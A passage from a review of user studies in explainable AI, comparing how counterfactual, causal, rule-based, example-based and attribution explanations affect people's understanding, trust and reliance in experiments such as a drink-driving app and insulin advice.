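Hase and Bansal's participants learned about a neural network from 16 cases, and nobody could state exactly what they had to learn. Other researchers have used systems simple enough to describe with an equation or a short list of rules. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared counterfactual explanations with plain causal sentences for a drink-driving app. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with examples for advice on insulin.

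### The psychological case for counterfactuals

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. Ruth Byrne, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, has a more specific theory of why counterfactuals should help. In her account, someone told that a man was over the alcohol limit because he drank on an empty stomach at first pictures only that situation. If they are told instead that he would have been under the limit on a full stomach, they picture both the real situation and the alternative, and can compare them.

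To support the theory, Warren and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at a single picture when they heard a causal statement and at several when they heard a counterfactual. People also draw some difficult inferences more readily from counterfactuals than from statements of fact. But picturing two situations takes more effort, and people who reflect on an imagined bad event come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. The theory therefore predicts that counterfactuals improve understanding only if picturing the second situation is worth the effort.

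Developers of counterfactual methods mostly assumed that counterfactuals help users. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) imagine a partygoer whose phone app predicts whether she is fit to drive. They think an example of a similar person who drank over a longer period and stayed under the limit would help her more than one of a similar person with the same result as hers, but they offer this as an intuition. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21 per cent included any user testing.

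### Learning a drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues built a simulated app, SafeLimit, that decides whether a person is over a legal limit of 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood. It relies on the Widmark equation, which in its usual form is

blood alcohol = A / (r × W) − β × t

Here A is the amount of alcohol, W the person's weight, t the time since drinking began and β the rate at which the body removes alcohol. The factor r is lower for women, so their estimates are higher. SafeLimit's estimate also depends on whether the stomach was full or empty. Even this small system is hard to learn from single cases because the features interact. For example, one more drink raises the estimate twice as much for a 50 kg woman as for a 100 kg woman.

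Warren and colleagues recruited 127 volunteers online and first gave them 40 training cases. Each case was a small table with a person's gender, weight, drinks, drinking time and stomach fullness. Participants answered "over", "under" or "don't know", then saw the app's decision with a sentence below it. For Sarah, who weighed 64 kg and had 4 drinks in 90 minutes on a full stomach, the counterfactual group read that she would have been under the limit with 3 drinks. The causal group read sentences such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions for 40 new people, without feedback or explanations.

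A program made each item by drawing a random case and changing one feature until the decision flipped. It changed the feature in steps of one drink, 15 kg or 15 minutes, or switched gender or stomach fullness to the other value. It discarded any case where changing the chosen feature could not flip the decision. Each feature supplied 16 of the 80 items, and half of the items were over the limit.

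| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The group shown counterfactuals scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the control group, which saw only the decision (p = .003). That is fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. The group shown causal sentences scored in between and did not differ significantly from the counterfactual group (p = .245) or the control group (p = .186). The two explanations may still have differed in how well they worked. A rough calculation from the group averages and spreads puts the true difference between them anywhere from 1.5 points in favour of causal sentences to 6 points in favour of counterfactuals.

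The accuracy figures cover both phases, and the effect of the explanations did not differ significantly between them. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time and the control group reached 59, so most of what people knew about the app came from the feedback or from what they already knew about alcohol, rather than from the explanations.

### Did the two sentences carry the same information?

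They did not, so it is hard to attribute the counterfactuals' small lead to the way people think about alternatives. The causal sentence repeats a number already in the table and adds only which feature to look at. The counterfactual sentence picks out the same feature and also gives a second solved case, in which the same person has had one drink fewer and gets the opposite decision. After 40 training items, the counterfactual group had seen the app's decisions for 80 cases, in pairs on either side of the limit. Warren and colleagues mention this difference when they discuss why people disliked the causal sentences.

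A counterfactual adds the most information when the feature is a number. "Under with 3 drinks" shows that Sarah's limit is between 3 and 4 drinks, which "over because she drank 4" does not. Stomach fullness has only two values, so a reader told "over because his stomach was empty" can guess that he would be under with a full one. If counterfactuals help because they supply a second case, they should have helped more with drinks, weight and time than with gender and stomach fullness. Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of the explanations depended on the feature (p = .335), but the test was weak because each phase had only eight items per feature. A better test would also show the control group the altered cases, as extra rows with their decisions.

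Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, came closer to giving both groups the same information. Their counterfactuals gave no alternative number. The counterfactual group read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, while the causal group read that she was under it because she drank few units. The sentences still differ, since "more" is a comparison and "few" is not, but neither contains a second solved case. The 177 participants rated the helpfulness of 16 such explanations and then predicted the app's decisions for 16 new cases. The two groups did equally well (p = .71). Every participant received explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind helped.

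Explanations of how a change would affect an outcome seem to work equally well whether the outcome is past or future. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) compared counterfactuals with "prefactuals", which describe how a change could alter a future outcome. In two experiments with a mock decision app, both kinds helped people understand the app equally well, and people were equally satisfied with them.

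### People preferred counterfactuals anyway

In the SafeLimit experiment, the counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group (p = .002) and trusted the app more (p < .001), but the group's predictions were not reliably better. As with the ratings in the income experiment, people's opinion of an explanation was a poor indicator of what they had learned from it. Warren and colleagues worry that such explanations could make people feel better about a system without giving them any insight into it.

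The scores in the table are less alarming. The counterfactual group did not score significantly higher than the control group on satisfaction (p = .369) or trust (p = .101). Much of the gap came from the causal group, whose ratings were the lowest of the three. The satisfaction questions included whether the explanation had enough detail, and people who had read 40 sentences repeating a number from the table could reasonably say it did not. The extra trust was not misplaced either, because SafeLimit was always right by the experiment's own standard.

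But missing detail can't be the whole reason. Celar and Byrne removed most of the difference in content, and people still rated counterfactuals as more helpful (p < .001) but did not predict any better. Here the wording itself seems to have made the explanations more appealing, which fits Byrne's idea that a counterfactual brings a second situation to mind.

### Yes-or-no features and numbers

Warren and colleagues also asked whether people learn categorical features, such as gender or a full stomach, more easily than continuous ones, such as weight. Between training and test, accuracy rose on the items about gender and stomach fullness (both p < .001) but not on those about drinks, weight or time. In the test phase, people did best on gender, and they did better on stomach fullness than on weight or time. Warren and colleagues suggest that these differences depend on how many values a feature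 takes. Drinking time had 60 values in the materials, weight had 36, and gender and stomach fullness had two each.

The paper's abstract describes this as people more readily understanding explanations that refer to categorical features. The data support a claim about the features but not about the explanations, because the pattern did not depend significantly on which explanation people had read, and the control group had read none.

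The result may also reflect how the program selected the items. With everything else equal, a woman's estimated blood alcohol is higher than a man's. The gender items included only people whose decision would flip if their gender were changed, so every woman in them was over the limit and every man was under it. Likewise, everyone with an empty stomach in the stomach items was over the limit. During the test, the screen named the feature to consider, for instance "Given this person's WEIGHT". Anyone who knew that women reach the limit sooner, or that an empty stomach raises blood alcohol, could answer those items from the value of that feature alone. This shortcut didn't work for weight, because a weight of 75 kg could go with either decision.

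Two more experiments followed, with 136 and 211 people. Warren's thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports that people again found categorical features easier and preferred counterfactuals, and that counterfactuals were slightly better for understanding than causal explanations. Celar and Byrne write that the two kinds of explanation helped accuracy equally, summarising the published account in Warren, Byrne and Keane's *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (2023). Both descriptions are compatible with counterfactuals leading by a point or two, a difference the experiments were too small to confirm.

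The finding has already influenced the design of methods. Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, observe that counterfactuals with only categorical changes are rare in real datasets, so their method converts numbers into categories. An applicant would then read that her credit score needs to go from bad to good, instead of from 3.4 to 4.6. It is unclear whether this helps her, because she no longer learns how far the score has to rise.

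### Familiar and unfamiliar systems

Prior knowledge could explain much of people's accuracy with a drink-driving app. To measure how much, Celar and Byrne relabelled the SafeLimit cases as cases from ChemSafe, an app that decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. Drinks became pH, drinking time became exposure duration, and an empty or full stomach became one of two technical codes. The numbers and the logic stayed the same, so the two versions differed only in what people already knew about the subject.

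The table gives the share of answers that matched the app's decisions. In two experiments, people predicted what the app would decide. In the other two, they imagined the details were their own and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical.

| App's decisions | Task | People | Drink-driving | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Predict the app | 177 | 66% | 56% |
| Correct | Decide for oneself | 173 | 63% | 57% |
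| Reversed | Predict the app | 184 | 42% | 52% |
| Reversed | Decide for oneself | 186 | 43% | 53% |

After seeing 16 cases with explanations, people predicting the chemical app's output scored 6 points above chance. The cases were hard because they were all close to the limit, but people scored 10 points higher on the same cases in the familiar version, SafeLimit. So a good part of their apparent understanding of SafeLimit came from what they already knew about alcohol.

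Celar and Byrne also tested apps in which they reversed every decision and explanation, so that a person might be under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. People studied 16 of these cases and then predicted the app's decisions. On drink-driving, their predictions matched the app only 42 per cent of the time, and so agreed with the real formula 58 per cent of the time. They had evidently kept using what they knew about alcohol. They failed to simulate the app, but a designer would hope for this response to a faulty one. People also rated its explanations as much less helpful than those of the equally reversed chemical app. However, an app that is always wrong is easier to catch than one that makes occasional mistakes, and Celar and Byrne note that one that is always wrong would never reach the market.

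With reversed decisions, counterfactuals did not receive significantly higher ratings than causal sentences or lead to significantly more matches with the app.

### Deciding for oneself

Counterfactuals had one clear benefit when people decided for themselves whether to drive or handle a chemical. If the app had been correct, people who had read counterfactuals matched its decisions more often than those who had read causal sentences (p < .03). Celar and Byrne argue that counterfactual thinking in daily life prepares people for their own future choices, so it may help more with those choices than with predicting a machine's decisions.

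The advantage of counterfactuals held in only eight of the 16 cases. People who read causal explanations did better on six, and the other two showed no real difference. Counterfactuals helped more when the right answer was that it was safe to go ahead, and causal explanations helped more when it was not. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works better when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it when the real outcome was good ("he would have been over the limit if..."), and a causal explanation mentions it when the real outcome was bad.

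A simpler reading is that much of the difference comes from a general shift towards agreeing to drive. Judging by the midpoints of the published intervals, people who had read counterfactuals were right about 15 points more often on the safe cases and about 8 points less often on the unsafe ones. Since agreeing to drive is right in a safe case and wrong in an unsafe one, they were more willing to drive in both. Their judgement may also have improved a little, because the gain was larger than the loss, but a greater willingness to drive would be a drawback in an app about drinking and driving. Celar and Byrne had also excluded 49 people with strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink, so the result applies to people who were open to persuasion.

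In the AIhub interview *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), researcher Ulrike Kuhl links better task performance to counterfactuals that describe how things could have gone better. She suggests that these match the goal of someone trying to do well. Celar and Byrne instead found an advantage for counterfactuals that describe how things could have gone worse. The tasks differed, and no experiment described here varied both the task and the direction of the counterfactuals.

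### Rules and examples for insulin advice

Van der Waa and colleagues asked people without diabetes to imagine themselves as patients who must choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictitious system advised a higher or lower dose than usual, based on six rules. For example, it advised a higher dose if the temperature was above 26 °C or the patient had slept less than six hours, and a lower dose before more than 17 minutes of exercise. Three other factors, including mood, had no effect on the advice. Each case listed three factors.

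Both kinds of explanation contained a contrast. A rule explanation gave the conditions under which the system would advise each dose, so it was partly a counterfactual. An example-based explanation described two similar past situations, one in which the current advice had been correct and one in which the other advice had been correct. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, which avoided the approximation errors of methods such as LIME, but the results don't show how well rules and examples generated by an algorithm would work. They expected rules to improve understanding because rules give the threshold, and examples to be more persuasive because they show cases where the system was right.

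In the experiment on understanding, 45 people in three equal groups studied 18 cases with rules, examples or no explanation. They then predicted the system's advice for 30 new cases and picked the factor that had decided it. The rule group was better than both other groups at picking the factor (p < .001 for each), while the example group was not significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = .796). Neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice.

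People who had read rules knew what the system looked at, but were no better at predicting its advice. One reason may be that the cases were too easy to guess, since people given no explanation picked the right factor nearly 70 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Participants also said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held. The test of factors was also closer to what the rules stated outright, whereas predicting the advice required people to remember a threshold and apply it.

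The rule group nevertheless believed more strongly than the group without explanations that it understood the system (p = .001). Across all participants, this belief had almost no correlation (−.007) with success in predicting the advice.

These results count against the view that a contrast is enough to produce understanding. Every explanation set the actual advice beside the alternative, but people who saw one predicted no better than people who saw only the cases. However, each group had only 15 people, and an experiment of that size has only about a one in four chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups.

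### Following wrong advice

A second experiment, with 45 different people, used a system that was right in two-thirds of cases. Some of its thresholds were wrong. For instance, it advised the higher dose only above 31 °C, when the correct threshold was 26 °C. During 18 practice cases, people learned whether each decision had been correct, so they could find out where the system made mistakes. They then made 30 decisions with the advice and its explanation in view.

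People given examples followed the advice more often than people given no explanations (p < .001), and so did people given rules (p = .049). The result for rules is fragile because it excludes one person in that group who followed the advice only a third of the time, and van der Waa and colleagues report that this exclusion affected the analysis. The difference between examples and rules was not significant (p = .068). Neither format significantly changed the number of correct decisions (p = .192).

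Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuaded people even when the advice was wrong. They measured how much advice people followed, right or wrong, so this conclusion depends on combining that result with the one for accuracy. If explanations lead people to follow more advice but leave accuracy the same, the extra advice must be wrong as often as it is right, so overreliance has increased. With so few people, though, accuracy may have risen by too little for the experiment to detect. Separate figures for right and wrong advice would have shown whether people followed more wrong advice.

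The design of the examples gives a reason to expect this kind of persuasion. On a day of 29 °C, the rule would show the system's threshold of 31, and a person who had learned from the practice cases that the correct threshold was 26 could spot the error. The example would show a past day when the same advice had worked, which would not help them see that it is wrong today.

Counterfactual explanations can also persuade people to change their choices. In five of Dai's experiments, people faced risky choices where the usual preference depends on how the options are worded. An AI system proposed the less usual option, and people switched to it when the proposal included a counterfactual explanation. In the classic form of such problems, both options have the same expected value, so switching shows that the explanation influenced people but is not an error.

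## What readers take from each format, and what they wrongly add

In the insulin experiment, rules helped people name the factor behind the advice but did not measurably help them predict the advice. Recognising what an explanation contains seems easier than knowing what follows from it. Two larger experiments are relevant to this gap. In one, Julien Delaunay asked people to pick out the features behind a prediction. In the other, Xuan and colleagues also asked questions that the explanations could not answer.

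### Picking out the features behind a prediction

Delaunay's doctoral thesis, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (2024), compared LIME attributions, Anchors rules and counterfactuals, presenting each as a chart or as text. *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* published a version of the experiment in 2025. In the thesis version, 280 people recruited online each worked with one of two neural networks. One used eight facts about US defendants, from the COMPAS dataset, to predict reoffending, and was right 67 per cent of the time. The other used 15 facts about people in Colombia, Peru and Mexico, such as their eating habits and family history, to predict whether they were underweight, healthy, overweight or obese. It was right 78 per cent of the time.

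Software usually draws attributions as bars and writes rules and counterfactuals as sentences, so a study of the formats can easily end up comparing charts with text. Delaunay presented all three formats both as bars and as bulleted lists. In a chart of a rule, each bar showed how much one condition added to the confidence in the prediction. In one rule for an "obese" prediction, a family history of obesity gave 50 per cent confidence, adding an age between 23 and 26 raised it to 71 per cent, and adding no physical activity raised it to 90 per cent.

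Each network had seven groups of 20 people. Six groups covered the combinations of three formats and two presentations, and a control group saw only the predictions. For each of four individuals, participants made their own prediction, saw the network's prediction and (except in the control group) its explanation, and ticked the features they thought the network had used. They could then change their own prediction.

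Delaunay scored the ticks on precision, the share of ticked features that the explanation mentioned, and recall, the share of mentioned features that the person ticked. This precision is unrelated to the precision of a rule. It differed between the formats for both networks (p < .001). On the weight data, median precision was 0.9 for rules, above 0.5 for attributions and about 0.3 for counterfactuals, much the same as in the control group. Recall differed between formats only on the weight data (p < .001), where people given any explanation did better than the control group. So people who read counterfactuals tended to find the changed features but also ticked many others.

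When people rated their understanding with the explanation in front of them, the ratings differed between formats on the weight data (p < .05) and were highest for rules. The formats did not differ significantly on the reoffending data, or in a final questionnaire for either network. The ratings did not correlate with precision or recall. Delaunay also asked everyone what was good and bad about the explanation, and some people in the control group didn't seem to notice that they hadn't been given one.

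### Charts or text?

Precision did not differ significantly between charts and text. On the weight data, people had higher recall with text for attributions and rules, and with charts for counterfactuals (interaction p < .01). Charts also raised people's confidence in their predictions more than text did (p < .01). Neither result appeared on the reoffending data. Delaunay tested the interaction on nine measures for each network, and 18 independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .01 by chance about one time in six.

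Other experiments also found little effect of presentation on understanding. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) compared graphs with tables in two domains, and people understood the model equally well with either. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method. People preferred occlusion-1, apparently because they liked text better than charts, but the study found no evidence that any version improved their objective comprehension. Presentation seems to affect how people feel about an explanation more than what they learn from it. The effect on feelings does not always go in the same direction, since Delaunay's participants gained more confidence from charts.

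### A perfect score for a wrong belief

Delaunay concludes that rules are the most effective way to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The precision scores can't support this, because he compared what people ticked with the explanation rather than with the network itself.

In the invented loan example, one counterfactual for the refused applicant mentions only late payments, although the model also uses income and debt. A reader who ticks all three features is right about the model but gets a precision of one third, because the counterfactual mentions only one of them. Another reader, who wrongly believes that the model uses only late payments and ticks only that, gets full marks for both precision and recall.

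The length of an explanation also affects how precise a reader's answers can be. For one person in the weight data, the attributions listed five features, the rule three and the counterfactual two. A reader who always ticks five features could reach a precision of 1 with those attributions but no more than 0.4 with the counterfactual.

Delaunay recognises part of this objection, noting that people who read a counterfactual aren't told whether other features also played a role, so they add features from their own preconceptions. In his 2023 defence slides, he also attributes the low understanding of counterfactuals partly to how he measured it. But the objection also applies to the high score for rules, because the network may have used features that the anchor leaves out. A precision of 0.9 shows that people kept to the features in the rule, but not whether they understood that the network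 could have used others.

### Questions the explanation cannot answer

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of understanding in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They distinguish explicated information, which a reader can establish from the explanation, from unspecified information, which is relevant but can't be established from the explanation. A reader who treats unspecified information as established is over-reading the explanation.

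The 200 participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues lived in the UK, and 79 per cent said they had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each worked with either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum much like the loan model. The models used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether a person was at high or low risk of a chronic disease. The researchers chose models simple enough to inspect so that they could be sure the explanations were correct. If a participant believed something the explanation did not support, a bad approximation of the model could not be the cause.

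Everyone saw four formats in random order. Feature importance was an unsigned ranking of features for the whole model, so it was not a feature attribution. The decision surface charted the predictions one person would get at different values of two features, with the others fixed. The counterfactual was a sentence, and the model architecture was the tree or equation itself. Each explanation concerned a new person and supposedly a new disease, which discouraged people from combining what they had learned from different explanations.

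For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it gave (explicated) and one about information it left out (unspecified). They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". These examples come from the decision tree version, and all the explicated statements shown are true.

| Format | Explicated: the explanation settles it | Unspecified: the right answer is "cannot infer" |
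|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | The model uses only three features, and insulin does not affect its predictions. | Raising BMI and age raises the predicted risk. |
| Decision surface | Glucose of 135 and BMI of 36 would change this person to high risk. | BMI and glucose are the most influential features for this person. |
| Counterfactual | With glucose of 160 and BMI of 35, this person's result would not have changed. | BMI and glucose are the most influential features for this person. |
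| Model architecture | Raising blood pressure to 130 would change this person to high risk. | Blood pressure has the most impact on this person's prediction. |

An importance ranking has no signs, so it cannot show whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the risk. The counterfactual in this example was that the person would have been at low risk with glucose of 150 and BMI of 29. It identifies a change that would make the risk low, but not how much each feature counted. When distances were scaled by how much each feature typically varies, the nearest counterfactual for the refused loan applicant was a higher income. A reader who concluded that income had counted most would be wrong, because income had an attribution of −0.5 and late payments had −0.9.

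### Accuracy and confidence

The table gives the share of correct answers. Xuan and colleagues report the figures for explicated information and, for unspecified information, the 39 per cent for counterfactuals. The other three figures for unspecified information are approximate and are calculated from their regression coefficients. The last column is a simple average of the two scores.

| Format | Explicated | Unspecified | Average |
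|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | 24% | 55% |
| Feature importance | 68% | 20% | 44% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | 46% |
| Model architecture | 50% | 27% | 39% |

People understood information that the explanation made explicit significantly better with decision surfaces and feature importance than with counterfactuals and the architecture. On unspecified information, they did significantly better with counterfactuals than with the architecture (p = .02), decision surfaces or feature importance (p < .001 for both). With those three formats, they scored below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among three answers.

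They did so because they seldom chose "cannot infer". It was the right answer to four of each person's eight questions, but people chose it only 1.875 times on average. The accuracy figures imply that about 1.1 of those choices were on the four unspecified statements and about 0.8 on the four explicated ones. People therefore chose it about 28 per cent of the time when it was right and 19 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely distinguish questions that the explanation answered from those it left open.

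Participants were only slightly less confident on the unspecified questions, averaging 66.7 out of 100 compared with 72.4 on the explicated ones. Their average accuracy was about 28 per cent on the unspecified questions and 64 per cent on the explicated ones. With every format, people who got the explicated question right were more confident than people who got it wrong. On the unspecified questions, people who over-read the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits when the format was feature importance (p < .001) or model architecture (p = .03). This difference was not significant for decision surfaces or counterfactuals.

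### Are the easiest formats the most misleading?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the formats people find easiest are also the easiest to misread. Participants rated the decision surface easiest to understand, followed by feature importance, the counterfactual and the architecture. The counterfactual scored 0.9 points below the decision surface and 1.4 above the architecture on a seven-point scale. Participants also considered it the least detailed of the four. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that counterfactuals also lowered self-rated understanding in a later experiment with loan applications.

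The comparison between the decision surface and the counterfactual is good evidence for the conclusion that people over-read easier formats more. In the decision tree version, the unspecified statement was the same for both, and more people over-read the decision surface, which was the easier format. But the architecture does not fit the pattern. People found it hardest, did worst on its explicated information, and still over-read it about as often as the two easy formats. In the regression, the architecture did not differ significantly from either of those formats on unspecified information. People who understood more of the explicated information did not over-read more either, scoring about the same as everyone else on unspecified information (p = .10). The link between ease and over-reading therefore depends mainly on one format, the counterfactual.

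The counterfactual may also have scored better because it confused people. Someone confused by an explanation may choose "cannot infer" for every question about it, which would be marked correct on the unspecified question. Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident participants chose this answer only slightly more often than others (1.95 times, against 1.875), but this check compared participants rather than formats. Knowing what share of people wrongly chose "cannot infer" for the explicated question about the counterfactual would help to distinguish confusion from caution.

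The explicated questions also differed in difficulty. People could answer the decision-surface question by finding a point on a chart. For the counterfactual question, they had to remember that the counterfactual was the smallest change that would work, and infer that a glucose of 160 and BMI of 35, a smaller change, could not have been enough. This difference may account for some of the gap between 85 and 53 per cent. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the statements varied, but think this had a negligible effect on the results.

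People's own knowledge must also have influenced their answers. Many people know that a high BMI is bad for health, and may have agreed for that reason that it raises the predicted risk, whatever the bars showed. A group that saw no explanation would have shown how often people believe these statements anyway.

### How people fill the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants usually interpreted correctly what an explanation showed directly. When they wanted to know something it didn't show directly, they made assumptions about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from those. They rarely concluded that the information was missing.

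Some participants saw that a feature's current value had lowered the prediction, and inferred what would happen if the value increased. A feature attribution does not show this. For example, two invented loan models gave the refused applicant the same attributions, but raising the income from 40 to 44 would add 0.2 to the score in one model and nothing in the other.

Four participants similarly took the direction of the change suggested by a counterfactual as the feature's general effect. Others saw curves of how one person's prediction changes as a single feature varies. The curves show that effect directly, but every participant also tried to rank the features by their curves' slope or shape. This fits Xuan and colleagues' result for decision surfaces, where most people wrongly accepted or rejected a statement about importance instead of saying they couldn't tell.

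Reading too much into a counterfactual can harm the reader. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers a loan applicant who tries to make the suggested change, assuming it will still work if other circumstances change slightly in the meantime. In the invented loan model, raising an applicant's income from 40 to 49 would secure the loan, with a score of +0.05. If his debt rises from 15 to 16 in the meantime, the score is −0.05 and the model rejects him again. The counterfactual was correct for a change in income alone, but it didn't guarantee the loan if his debt changed too. The paper proposes attaching a card to each counterfactual, with an interpretation that is valid for the model in question.

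Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing an explanation's limitations would be enough, because any explanation leaves out too much to list and people might not know how to apply the list. They suggest pairing explanations, such as feature importance and a counterfactual, so that each gives information readers would otherwise make up. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) develops this into a method for choosing pairs that correct likely misreadings without repeating each other. The income experiment is a reason for caution, since seeing four explanations side by side barely changed people's accuracy. However, those four were not chosen to correct one another, and two well-matched explanations would be less to read.

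### What this means for comparing formats

A comprehension test that asks only about what the explanation shows can favour a format from which people readily infer too much. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, feature importance beats the counterfactual by 15 points on questions about explicated information alone, but the counterfactual is about 2 points ahead if questions about unspecified information count equally. The decision surface ranks first either way. A lender worried about applicants acting on false beliefs might give the questions about unspecified information more than equal weight.

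The two experiments score the same belief in opposite ways. Someone who reads a counterfactual about glucose and BMI and concludes that these were the features that mattered would get full marks for precision in Delaunay's test, but would be wrong to call them the most influential in Xuan and colleagues' test. Part of the disagreement about whether people understand counterfactuals is over which answer is correct.

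Tests in which people predict the model's output are less vulnerable to this problem, because the experimenter checks their answers against the model. Readers who assume that a feature has an effect it doesn't have will get some predictions wrong, though an assumption that happens to be true of the model will help them. Readers had to make an assumption of this kind to predict the decision for a second loan applicant, whether they were shown attributions, counterfactuals or neighbours. Over-reading and sensible generalisation both involve going from a known case to an unknown one, but in sensible generalisation the reader has good grounds for doing so and knows that it is a guess. A forward simulation test that doesn't ask readers how confident they are can't detect that difference.

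Delaunay proposes that future studies fit the test to the format, with what-if questions for counterfactuals, picking out important features for rules, and applying the explanation to similar cases for attributions. This would test each format on its strengths, but scores from three different tests can't be compared. It would be better to ask every group for the same predictions, let them answer "cannot tell", and include some cases that each explanation leaves open. A format would then do well if it helped people both predict the model and recognise when they were guessing.

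## Reoffending and forest cover: the same formats with and without prior knowledge

Readers fill the gaps in an explanation with what they already know, so the same format may work well on one subject and badly on another. Wang and Yin (2021) tested four formats on two subjects in *Are Explanations Helpful?* In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 people predicted whether or not the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Wang and Yin's 2022 journal article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, adds a third experiment with a more complex model.

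### Deciding before and after seeing the model's prediction

Participants saw either no explanation or one of four formats: feature importance, feature attributions (which Wang and Yin call "feature contribution"), nearest neighbours or counterfactuals. After a tutorial and a survey about their familiarity with the task and with algorithms, they worked through 32 cases. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and any explanation, and then gave a final answer. The model was confident about some cases and unsure about others. An exit survey tested what participants had learned about the model.

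The group without explanations also saw the model's predictions, so its members could learn from them how the model behaved. A gain over this group is therefore evidence that the explanation itself helped. Hase and Bansal did not include a group like this.

Asking people for an answer before they see the model's helps an experimenter tell whether someone who matched the model followed it or had agreed with it all along. But people who have already answered may defend their answer, or may read the explanation only when the model disagrees with them. The results may not carry over to an office where staff see the recommendation straight away. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Trust is the Same* that experiments differ on whether they ask for a first answer. They compared the two procedures directly, along with the presence of explanations and users' knowledge of the subject.

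### Understanding the model

Wang and Yin's first requirement is that an explanation should improve people's understanding of the model. The exit survey measured this with factual questions and also asked people how well they thought they understood the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed how 32 papers measured understanding, describes three kinds of question that Wang and Yin asked. People picked the features that most and least influenced the model's predictions, stated how the prediction changes when only one feature changes (that feature's marginal effect), and guessed what the model would predict for a given case.

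The formats do not prepare people equally well for these questions. The table sets out what a careful reader could get from each.

| Format | Most and least influential feature | Effect of changing one feature | Prediction for another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Stated outright | No direction given | Little help |
| Feature attribution | Given for one case; the reader must combine several | Direction can be inferred from the sign and the feature's value | Can be estimated by adding up likely effects |
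| Nearest neighbours | Hardly any help | Hardly any help | Can be guessed if a similar case is known |
| Counterfactual | Names features that would flip the prediction, without ranking them | Shown for one change to one case | Can be guessed close to the original case |

Someone who saw an importance ranking only has to remember which feature was at the top, while someone who saw attributions has to form a general picture from many cases. In the invented loan model, for example, late payments had the largest attribution for the first applicant, but income matters most for an applicant with an income of 20 and otherwise average values, whose attributions are −1.5 for income and 0 for the other two features.

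The question about marginal effects suits attributions better, but readers still have to infer the direction of the effect. If income has a negative attribution, the reader has to notice that this applicant's income is below average to conclude that a higher income would raise the score rather than lower it. A counterfactual shows the direction directly, but only for the features it changes.

Counterfactuals best suit what-if questions, such as whether the prediction would flip if a defendant had one fewer prior offence. A total score for understanding therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the survey contains. Chen and colleagues list experiments by other researchers that use what-if questions.

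### Recognising the model's uncertainty

The second requirement is that explanations help people notice when the model is unsure. The 32 cases included both confident and unconfident predictions, so the experimenters could check whether people relied on the model more when it was confident.

In principle, a counterfactual gives a good clue to the model's confidence, because a larger required change suggests a clearer decision. In the loan model, the applicant with an income of 46, a debt of 15 and 2 late payments scores −0.1, and reducing the debt to 13 would be enough for approval. An applicant with average income and debt and 6 late payments scores −1.8 and would need 4 fewer late payments.

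Attributions contain a similar clue, but it is harder to read. They are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9 for the first of these applicants, and 0, 0 and −3.3 for the second. Every nonzero attribution counts against the applicant, so a reader has to add the average score of 1.5 to each sum to see that the first applicant ends just below zero and the second far below it. Neighbours with different outcomes also suggest uncertainty. An importance ranking for the whole model gives no clue, because it is the same for every case.

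### Calibrating trust

The third requirement is calibrated trust, which means people should follow the model's prediction when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Wang and Yin sorted trust into appropriate trust, overtrust (the overreliance defined earlier) and undertrust (rejecting a correct prediction).

Suppose a model is right on 24 of 32 cases, and a participant accepts 20 of its correct predictions and 6 of its wrong ones. That makes 22 cases of appropriate trust (20 correct predictions accepted and 2 wrong ones rejected), 6 of overtrust and 4 of undertrust. Someone who always followed the model would have 24 cases of appropriate trust, 2 more than this participant, without noticing any of the model's 8 errors.

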